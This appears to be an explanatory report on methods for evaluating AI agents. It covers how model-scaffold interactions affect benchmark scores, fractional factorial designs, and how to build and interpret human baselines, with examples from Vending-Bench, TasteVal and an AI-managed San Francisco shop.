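The variance attributed to the model-scaffold pair includes true interaction, but also noise and unlabeled differences, such as a newer version of the same scaffold. File errors can also inflate it. Two runs had results files that wrongly marked nearly every task as failed, and including them would have raised the pair's variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

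### Removing one component

Replacing a whole scaffold changes its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules all at once. The comparison shows which package works better, but not which part of it helped. For that, Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold of their own with three components they could switch off one at a time:

- Summaries, which condense the older history when it gets too long.
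- A plan, which the model keeps up to date and sees on every turn.
- Direct tools, which the model can call without first searching for them.

On tasks in a web browser, two models' scores changed as follows:

| Component removed | Qwen3.6 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| None (full score) | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Summaries | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| Plan | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Direct tools | 0.00 | −0.15 |

GPT-OSS's three losses add up to 0.50, although its full score was 0.18. Each component seems nearly essential for this model, so dividing the 0.18 among them would be meaningless.

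Qwen's results are easier to misread. Removing the plan alone made no difference, and neither did removing direct tools alone, but removing both might. Each could be making up for the loss of the other, as in the kiosk example where either upgrade was enough. Similarly, if a shop agent records every order in both a customer database and its own notes, the orders are lost only if both are deleted.

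An experimenter who suspects that two components can substitute for each other should also run the agent without either. The extra loss is

loss without both − loss without the first − loss without the second

A positive result means the components compensate for each other, while a negative result, which seems likely for GPT-OSS, means they depend on each other. Three components give only eight combinations, so testing all of them is practical on short tasks.

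### Whether stronger models need less help

A more capable model might recover by itself from problems that a good scaffold would have prevented. Scaffolds would then matter less as models improved. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered this prediction before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question:

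- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, which splits the work into three roles.
- Planner-then-executor, which writes a full plan before using any tools.

The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points:

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
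| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On easier questions, the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds shrank from the weakest Claude model to the strongest. On harder questions, Opus had the largest gap in the study, scoring 84% in its best scaffold and 56% in its worst. Starace therefore rejects the prediction that the three leading models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would have smaller gaps than Haiku and Sonnet. That seems right as a warning against assuming that scaffolds will stop mattering, but the leading models did have smaller gaps on average, even on the harder questions (17 points against 24). Opus is the exception, and five models are too few to show a general trend in either direction.

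The 28 points may also overstate how much the scaffold's structure helped Opus. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor. The other two had identical tools and improved Opus's results over ReAct by nearly the same amount, so the tools could account for much of the gap. A software fault also ended some of the Claude models' attempts. The table excludes those attempts, and counting them as failures reduces Opus's gap to 14 points.

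The jump was even bigger on CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
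| Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent but about 36 points higher with Claude Code, so someone who used only CORE-Agent would conclude that the newer model was worse. The developers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

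The gap was much smaller when many of the same researchers tested a revised version of the benchmark. In Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. The new version had corrected grading and some different tasks, and either change could have narrowed the gap. Claude Code's advantage did not carry over to Opus 4.6, which scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92% in Claude Code, a result that neither of the developers' explanations would predict. The scaffold still had a large effect with GPT-5.4, which scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold.

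A scaffold can also affect results without changing the overall score. On the revised benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the comparison used one run per scaffold. In the logs, the scaffolds also appear to have changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image of a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex runs.

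### One common scaffold or the best for each

These results have led evaluators to disagree about how to compare models fairly. Some would put every model in the same scaffold, and others would use the scaffold that works best for each model.

The case for a common scaffold is that scores otherwise mix the effects of the model and the scaffold. If one company tests its model in a scaffold it spent months refining and a rival uses a plain loop, the scores can't show which model is better. Most published comparisons used to have this problem. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) searched earlier work on nine benchmarks and a dozen model configurations. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of those models in the same scaffold. The leaderboard filled this gap with standard scaffolds, including CORE-Agent.

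There is also evidence that running models in one shared scaffold can give representative results. Terminal-Bench's developers ran many models in a reference scaffold, Terminus 2. Bulut estimated 25 models' abilities without using those runs, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2.

A shared scaffold isn't necessarily neutral between models. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 49 points, but when each model runs in its own developer's scaffold, GPT-5.4 leads by one task. A reader who saw only the CORE-Agent results would think Opus 4.6 was far better at reproducing research, when GPT-5.4 mainly worked badly with that scaffold.

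A shared scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing so many of a task's steps that the model hardly affects the result. Zhang and colleagues found this in ComtradeBench, a test of downloading and cleaning trade data. Its standard scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. On one task, seven models submitted identical files. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still got everything right, two got nothing right, and GPT-4o averaged 0.4.

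The case for giving each model its best scaffold is that serious users will look for a setup that suits the model. They learn little about what it can do from a low score in an unsuitable scaffold. After the Opus 4.5 result, the leaderboard's developers said their assumption of a "loose coupling" between models and scaffolds might no longer hold, and began to consider choosing scaffolds for specific models.

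This approach makes the result depend on how much effort evaluators put into finding a good scaffold. Starace notes that the evaluation organisation METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study, and less on the rest. Choosing the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result. If a model is equally good in three scaffolds and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best of the three will be about 4 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. They should also give each model the same tuning budget.

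Testing models in the same scaffold and comparing complete systems are useful for different decisions. A firm deciding whether to replace the model in its shop agent should test both models in its existing scaffold, because it plans to keep that scaffold. A firm buying its first agent should compare complete systems. A government that wants warning of what a model could do needs results from a good scaffold, since a poor one could hide the model's abilities.

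A claim that one model is generally better should hold in more than one scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined how often current leaderboards can support such a claim. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking contains no irrelevant variation. Across nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

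Adding tasks would barely help. With unlimited tasks on one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking is

V / (V + I / k)

where V is the variance between models, I is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. If V and I are equal, testing in one scaffold can never achieve more than 0.5, while four scaffolds could reach 0.8. On the benchmarks studied, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.1.

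These estimates look more pessimistic than Bulut's small pair effects, but they are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On the study's version of SWE-bench, only two of the 24 models ran with both scaffolds, so the interaction estimate for that benchmark must depend heavily on the researchers' statistical assumptions.

### From an hour to a month

None of these shares measures how much the model would contribute to a shop's profit over a month. Benchmarks usually start each task from scratch, so an agent can't benefit from a supplier it found earlier or suffer from a bad note it wrote. A memory tool that doesn't improve scores on such a benchmark could still be the most valuable part of a shop agent.

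The medical experiments show how a component's effect can depend on the length of the task. Attempts lasted at most an hour, and at the scaffolds' normal settings only 2% to 5% of them used summaries of old history. To test summaries properly, Wang and colleagues had to restrict how much text the model could take in. Even then, removing the summaries did not clearly change Qwen's score on short calculation tasks, but it lowered the score by 0.39 on the much longer browser tasks. In a shop that runs for a month, the history would exceed the model's limit repeatedly.

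Small advantages also compound. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each day of losing track of a large order, and a better scaffold reduces this to 0.5%. The difference on any one day is 1.5 percentage points, but over 30 days the chance of losing no orders is 0.98³⁰ = 55% with the old scaffold and 0.995³⁰ = 86% with the new one.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that performance depends on the model and scaffold together, and that good prompts alone can't keep an agent coherent over a long series of actions. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the scaffold's share of the variance grows with time. A better model's advantages also compound, and a strong model may write its own notes and procedures, which would make the scaffold less important. Only long runs can show which effect is larger.

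Crossing models with scaffolds also takes the most time when runs are long. Repeating the medical study's design of five models, five scaffolds and three runs would take 75 shop-months, or more than six years in a single shop.

### Running part of the grid

A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen part of the grid. Suppose that a firm with several shops wants to test a new model, a customer database, compulsory price checks and a supervising agent like Project Vend's CEO. Every combination of the four would take 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 shop-months. The following half would take eight:

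| Run | Model | Database | Price checks | CEO agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | No | No | No |
| 2 | New | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Old | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | New | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Old | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | New | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | Old | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 | New | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A before-and-after comparison would use only runs 1 and 8. The other six runs make it possible to separate the effects of the changes. Each model appears in four runs, and every other component is present in two of those four. The model's effect is therefore the average profit of runs 2, 4, 6 and 8 minus the average of runs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The effects of the other three components are calculated the same way, so every run contributes to all four estimates.

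If monthly profit has a standard deviation of $1,000, each estimate has a standard error of

1,000 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ $707

Testing one change at a time against the old setup would take 20 shop-months for the same precision, four for the old setup and four for each change. It would also measure each change's effect only in the old setup, while the fractional design averages that effect over shops with and without the other changes.

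Running only half the combinations loses some information about interactions. To find out whether price checks help one model more than the other, the firm would compare runs 1, 3, 6 and 8 with runs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The same comparison is also the test of whether the database and the CEO agent affect each other, so if the difference is large, the firm can't tell which interaction caused it. The firm can assume that the less plausible interaction is small, or run the other eight combinations to separate the two. Each component's own effect is also mixed with an interaction among the other three, but this is usually a smaller problem.

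The firm should assign the eight setups to its shops at random, so that the busiest lobby doesn't automatically get the newest model. Eight shops is a plausible number, since Andon Labs already had seven vending machines in August 2025. Differences between lobbies would still add noise, which the firm could reduce by subtracting each shop's profit in an earlier month when all the shops used the same setup.

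With eight shop-months, the design would reliably detect effects of about $2,000 a month, but not effects much smaller than that. The firm also can't measure noise directly unless it repeats some runs. Runs 1 and 8 would be sensible ones to repeat first, because comparing them also shows the combined effect of all the upgrades.

A company with many models and many complete scaffolds could use a different shortcut, based on Bulut's advice to leaderboards, and run every model in one reference scaffold and one strong model in every scaffold. With four models and four scaffolds, that takes 7 runs instead of 16. The company would predict the other nine results by adding the model and scaffold effects.

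Those predictions are accurate only if interactions are small. In Bulut's simulations, predictions for untested pairs were off by about 5 percentage points when interactions were small and by 14 to 15 when they were large. The error would have been much larger for the CORE-Bench results. Given Opus 4.1's scores in both scaffolds and Opus 4.5's 42% in CORE-Agent, adding the effects would predict a score of about 33% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but it scored 78%. A few test runs among the nine untested pairs would help show whether the company's own agents have interactions that large.

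## Human operators as the baseline

A grid of models and scaffolds compares agents only with other agents. If every combination loses money on the hypothetical snack kiosk, the firm doesn't know whether the agents run it badly or the lobby is a bad location. It could find out by having experienced clerks run the kiosk for a few months. The task is probably hard if the clerks lose money too, but if they make $900 a month, the agents are probably weak.

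### Which people, and under what conditions

A clerk may differ from the agent in many ways besides being human, and any of them could explain a gap in profit. An experimenter therefore has to match these conditions, or at least report how they differed:

- Information: do both see the same sales records, and has either dealt with these customers before?
- Tools: can both search the web, and does the clerk have a spreadsheet?
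- Time: how many hours does each work, and over how many days?
- Money: do both start with the same budget, and does the profit include the clerk's wages and the agent's computing costs?
- Incentives: does the clerk earn more if the kiosk does well?
- Practice: did the clerk get a trial month, and did the firm refine the agent's instructions on earlier runs?
- Help: whom can each of them ask when they get stuck?

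How closely the clerk's working conditions should match the agent's depends on what the firm wants to know. If it wants to know who makes better decisions, the clerk should work through the same tablet and email account as the agent. But if it is deciding whether to replace the clerk, the clerk should work in the lobby as usual, because that is what the firm would be giving up.

The choice of person also changes what the comparison means:

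| Baseline | At the kiosk | If the agent earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | An office worker who has never run a shop | The agent copes better than an untrained person |
| Expert | A shopkeeper with ten years' experience | The agent may be good enough to replace a professional |
| Person with AI help | The same shopkeeper, using the agent's model | The person's involvement didn't help |
| Estimated ideal strategy | A calculation of the best orders and prices | The estimate was too low |

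*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Its rules for human baselines would suit agent experiments too. A report should give the number of people, their qualifications, how the experimenters recruited them, and their scores with a measure of uncertainty. It should state how much time and what resources people had, how long they took, and what motivated them to do well. It should also describe any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

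Many of these rules draw on a 2025 paper about human baselines by Wei and colleagues. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Wei's group warns that small samples make baselines noisy and recommends working out in advance how many people a study needs. Bored or rushed participants do badly, which makes the AI look more capable than it is.

A complete report can still describe a bad baseline. If five unpaid volunteers each gave up after ten minutes, saying so would warn readers but wouldn't make the comparison useful.

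### One person and a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) compared models with a person in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. Each operator started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and ordered and priced the stock. The score was the final value of the cash and unsold goods. Each model had five runs. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours, using the same tools as the models through a chat interface.

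| Operator | Runs | Average final value | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| Person | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335 | $266 |

These models are long out of date, but the comparison illustrates what one person's result can show. A novice made a profit with those tools, so the task was possible and GPT-4o's losses need another explanation.

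Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human operator on average, but its worst run fell below the human's only run. That shortfall means very little, because Sonnet had five runs and the human had one. If all six results came from the same distribution, the lowest would still be Sonnet's five times out of six. Backlund and Petersson point out this imbalance. They also expect human results to vary much less than the models', which is plausible, but nobody can measure variation from one session.

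Sonnet's higher average is more informative, though another person might have made $200 or $3,000. If people's results and Sonnet's both had a standard deviation as large as the $1,374 gap between the person's result and Sonnet's average, the experiment would need 16 people and 16 runs of Sonnet, by the rule of thumb for comparing two models. At five hours each, the people would need 80 hours.

The person also had fewer simulated days, because the five hours ran out on day 67, when the machine was still selling. Sonnet's runs lasted about 124 days on average. If the person had kept gaining about $5 a day until day 124, the final value would have been about $1,140. The shorter run therefore probably explains only part of the gap, unless the person's profits would have grown quickly with practice.

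Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' newer version, runs for a simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, takes this to mean that even top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled-human performance. But the estimate isn't based on any person's actual result.

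In the first Vending-Bench, the only human participant made a profit of $344 and Sonnet averaged $1,718, so a good strategy could earn at least about five times as much as that person did. If people fell equally far short of the $63,000 that a good strategy would earn in Vending-Bench 2, they would finish the year with less than $13,000. The $63,000 figure shows how much room for improvement remains, but a model that earns $20,000 could be far from ideal and still better than most people.

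### How long the test lasts

The time limit can determine whether AI agents or human experts score higher. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues at METR gave both groups seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

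The agents of 2024 worked quickly but gained much less than people from extra time. An experimenter can show this difference by recording both sides' scores at several points during the run. With only the final scores, readers can't tell whether the other side would have won if the run had ended a day earlier or later.

For a live business, the right time limit depends on what the firm is deciding. A firm that needs someone to cover its kiosk for a weekend should compare the clerk and the agent over the first two days, while one that wants a permanent manager should give both several months, including time to learn what customers like.

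### Six days on someone else's question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that takes people months. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the paper's findings because they weren't online yet.

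The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the kind of data given to an AI model for tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model and a separate budget for experiments.

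The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow. In the project on tables, for example, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work.

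The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have graded a different approach harshly. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that some core team members are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

The rejections are still believable. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. An AI reviewer the agents consulted also never recommended accepting their drafts, although it might have rejected good papers too.

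It is hard to say whether people would have done better under the same conditions, because the study had no human researchers working to the same six-day limit, and the original authors had much more time and computing power. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the time limit hardly mattered, because the agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent and the graders mainly criticised the agents' judgement. That is a good reason to think these agents wouldn't have succeeded with another month, but it doesn't show whether a human team could have written an acceptable paper in six days.

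The choice of questions may also have favoured people. Each came from a project that researchers had already turned into a finished paper, so the study could not have included questions that people had worked on for months without making progress.

A matched test would use researchers from the same field who hadn't seen the papers. They would get the same questions, budgets and six-day deadline as the agents, and reviewers would grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them. An editor might have to rewrite every paper in one style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the agents' prose. If the human papers also scored 1 or 2, the deadline would be a better explanation for the low scores than the agents' lack of judgement.

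### Repeating the failures with another agent

A poor scaffold could also have held the agents back. To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent's experiments were also too small to settle the question, and its paper made no new contribution.

| | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Small experiments, no new contribution | Not run |
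| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not run | Small experiments, no new contribution |

The rerun is good evidence that these failures aren't peculiar to one combination of model and scaffold. It can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because both changed together. The instructions might also have produced the same mistakes in both runs, since Codex received nearly the same ones as OpenClaw.

The differences between the runs are just as hard to attribute. The Opus agent finished with 59% of its model budget left, while the GPT agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. The GPT agent also found and used a dataset with real changes, whereas the Opus agent had mostly created artificial ones. The new model, the new scaffold or chance could explain these differences.

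Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, would help separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. However, GPT-5.6 Sol might do poorly simply because it can't use OpenClaw effectively. GPT-5.3 Codex, an older OpenAI model, had that problem in an early pilot.

### Changing only who chooses the experiments

A research agent can fail because it chooses bad experiments or because it programs good ones badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated these skills by having the same coding agent, running on Opus 4.8, carry out all the experiments. A model or a human expert described an experiment in words. The coding agent programmed it, ran it and reported the result, and the model or expert then decided what to try next. Nobody told the coding agent whether it was working for a person or a model.

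The eight tasks included choosing training data for language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Every attempt had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip and 120 hours in total. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The experts had relevant research experience, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

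The main measure is how much computing time each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it used experiments more efficiently than the best expert on each task.

A model gets no credit for how far it exceeds the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with the slightly older Opus 5.0, then multiply by Opus 5.0's own advantage or disadvantage against the experts. The 2.3 figure depends on this conversion being accurate.

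Both sides had the same coding agent and the same computing budget, so a better programmer or a faster chip can't explain the model's lead. But the coding agent ran on a Claude model, and it might have followed instructions from another Claude model better than instructions from a person.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether dividing the work made models perform worse. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it chose experiments for the coding agent and 0.80 when it did both jobs itself. This suggests the division made little difference to that model, although the interval for the ratio of the two runs from 0.69 to 1.67. Jaffe and Sherburn did not run this test on the experts, and a researcher who normally notices problems while writing code might lose more from handing the programming over.

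In another respect, the baseline was strict, because it compared the model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt. With 24 experts and eight tasks, that attempt was on average the best of three. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of three is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert. Opus 5.5 would probably have beaten the average expert by a wider margin, but the best of three experts is still far from the best in the world.

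An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert, including salary at $119 an hour. The compute multiplier is the relevant figure for a laboratory that is short of chips, but the saving of almost $9,000 per attempt also matters to one that is short of money. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that a model given the experts' budget could do even better.

Newer models also seem to make better use of long runs. 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs found a better solution after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. So RE-Bench's finding that agents gain little from extra time may now hold less strongly.

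People still had some better habits than Fable 5.1. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

TasteVal and the shadow evaluations seem to give conflicting results about AI researchers. This is partly because Opus 5.5 is newer than the model in the shadow evaluations. But Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, also came close to the best experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84.

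TasteVal's tasks have a clear score that a researcher can check after each experiment, unlike open-ended research questions. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder versions, so they might have done worse too. The human baselines in the two studies also differed, since TasteVal's experts had the same limits as the models, while the NeurIPS researchers had months.

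### People who use AI themselves

Many professionals now work with AI, so a person without it can be an unrealistic baseline. In Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, people and agents did the work of an applied scientist who builds an AI system for a business. They had to find out what a simulated client wanted, build the system and test it. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The table compares them with Opus 4.8 working alone in the benchmark's own scaffold, averaged over three successful attempts:

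| Task | Two people with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Checking documents for policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

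The agent beat the two people's average on three of the seven tasks, but it beat both of them only at making slides. On six tasks, the two people's scores differed from each other by more than their average differed from the agent's score. With only two people, we can't say much about how a typical applied scientist would compare with the agent.

Because both sides used Opus 4.8, this comparison comes closer to measuring what a person adds to the model than to measuring human skill against AI skill. Including more people wouldn't change that. One likely contribution is asking the client better questions. People uncovered 83% of the requirements that the client would reveal only when asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best model on this measure.

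The scaffold is a confound, however, because the people had Claude Code, while the agent worked in a different scaffold with a shorter time limit. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code for another analysis. Those runs would be a better baseline because they used the same scaffold as the people. The experimenters could also give a third group the tasks without any AI, to show how much people gain from it.

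Nadgir and colleagues, who revised CORE-Bench, had five people attempt to reproduce results from 20 published papers. Each person attempted five papers by hand and five with an agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and the split was random. Every paper had at least one attempt of each kind, so the easy papers couldn't all be done only with the agent. When working by hand, people could search the web but not use generative AI.

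Manual sessions took 2.11 times as long as sessions with an agent. The true difference is probably larger, because 5 of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit, while none of the 25 agent sessions did. A session that would have taken five hours counts as three.

The random assignment makes this good evidence of a time saving. But the researchers had no verified answers to check the reproductions against, so the study can't show whether the faster sessions were as accurate. The five people also co-wrote the study, and all had master's degrees in data science and experience of such work, so others might save more or less time.

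The random assignment estimates the effect of giving a person an agent, not how the person compares with the agent. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work once the person had started it, so most of the saving may have come from replacing people's work rather than helping with it. A third group of sessions with no human help would show how often the person was needed.

### A shop without a human twin

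Companies that use agents often do not compare them with human workers. Between July and October 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Among those whose agents were in regular or trial use, 39% compared them with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or a human worker. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed.

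Pan and colleagues learned in interviews that an agent can be hard to compare with the technology it replaced. The old process often combines people, ageing software and shared documents, so it is hard to find a single part that corresponds to the agent. For example, one company's human resources agent replaced a process that was partly manual and partly automated. The company can still compare the old and new processes as a whole by recording the time, cost and mistakes in each from start to finish.

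Of the builders who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred agents. This figure probably overstates how often builders prefer agents, because it covers only agents that had reached regular or trial use. A team that found its employees did the job better might never have deployed an agent.

A live business is even harder to match with a human baseline. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with human staff and an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude models. In September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was losing money but its employees were content.

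A human might have lost just as much in the same place, so those losses don't show that Luna is a bad manager. The shop may also not need a profit to serve its purpose. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear reason for the shop to exist except as marketing for Andon Labs. If that is right, some of the losses are an advertising cost, and a human manager told to make money would have had a different job from Luna's.

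Individual decisions also need a human baseline. In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Forgetting the policy was clearly a failure, but we can't tell whether Luna was unusually patient with the employee without knowing how long human managers tolerate lateness in similar shops.

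A human-run shop comparable to Andon Market would need a similar location, rent, starting budget and number of staff, and its manager would need the same freedom to choose the stock. The manager's pay should count as a cost, as should Luna's computing and the time Andon Labs' engineers spend on Luna. Publicity would be harder to match, because some people visit Andon Market to see a shop run by AI. If the human-run shop opened next door, the two would also compete for customers.

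The human manager could work remotely under Luna's name and send messages through the same channels. Customers and staff would then treat both managers alike, provided that the employees had agreed in advance not to know which one they had. The experimenter should also swap the managers halfway through, since one location may simply be better than the other. Suppose the monthly results were:

| | First half | Second half |
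|---|---|---|
| Shop A | −$4,000 (AI) | −$3,000 (human) |
| Shop B | −$1,000 (human) | −$2,000 (AI) |

In the first half, the AI seems to lose $3,000 a month more than the human. Averaged over both halves, the AI loses $3,000 a month and the human loses $2,000, a difference of $1,000. The other $2,000 of the original gap came from shop A's worse location. The swap doesn't remove every problem, because each manager inherits the other's stock and staff, and two shops are too few to rule out luck.

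Running a second shop for a year as a baseline is expensive, which is probably the main reason so few experimenters do it. A cheaper option is to show several experienced shop managers the information Luna had on a given day and ask what they would order, charge or say to a late employee. Their answers would show where Luna's decisions were unusual, but not how customers would have responded to the alternatives.

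## Fixing the environment and counting human help

Experimenters can simulate customers to find out how they would have responded to a different decision. They can repeat the same month in a simulated shop as often as they like, with a different model or scaffold each time. Alternatively, they can keep the shop and its people real and record what those people contributed, including every time someone helped the agent.

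### A vending machine made of software

In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson replaced suppliers, customers and workers with software. The agent looks up wholesalers online and emails them. If the address is real, GPT-4o writes a reply using information about that wholesaler from a web search, and the reply arrives the next simulated day. The goods arrive a few days after the agent sends a proper order. A second AI agent stands in for the person who stocks the vending machine and collects the cash.

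A formula simulates the customers, calculating once a day how many units of each product they buy. GPT-4o sets three numbers for each product: a reference price, the usual daily sales at that price, and the price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to a change in price. For example, a drink might sell 10 cans a day at $2, with an elasticity of 1.5. If the agent charges 20% more, sales fall by about 30%, to 7 cans. The formula then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds some random noise.

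Most runs take 5 to 10 hours. With an equally fast simulation of Anthropic's office shop, experimenters could answer questions that remained after the real shop's trial. They could run the same three months 20 times with the CEO agent and 20 times without it. They could also test five models in five scaffolds, three times each, in at most 750 hours, and run the tests in parallel. The same tests would take more than six years in one real shop.

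But a simulation can only test situations that someone has built into it. Vending-Bench's customers can't ask for discounts, so a CEO agent that was very good at refusing them would look useless there. Vending-Bench 2 fills some of the gaps. According to Epoch AI, it added adversarial suppliers, delayed or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Futurism reports that Andon Labs drew on its experience with real vending machines for the new version, and that even trusted suppliers can now go out of business.

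### Fitting a simulation to real sales

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) relied less on a language model's guesses in *AutoVend*, building their simulator from six months of sales records from 99 real vending machines. In the simulation, one agent runs 20 machines for 180 days from a shared warehouse and pays for each restocking visit. The machines stand in five types of location, such as factories and campuses, which differ in customer tastes, price sensitivity and holiday effects. Every model runs the same 20 machines with the same random seed, which fixes the simulator's random draws.

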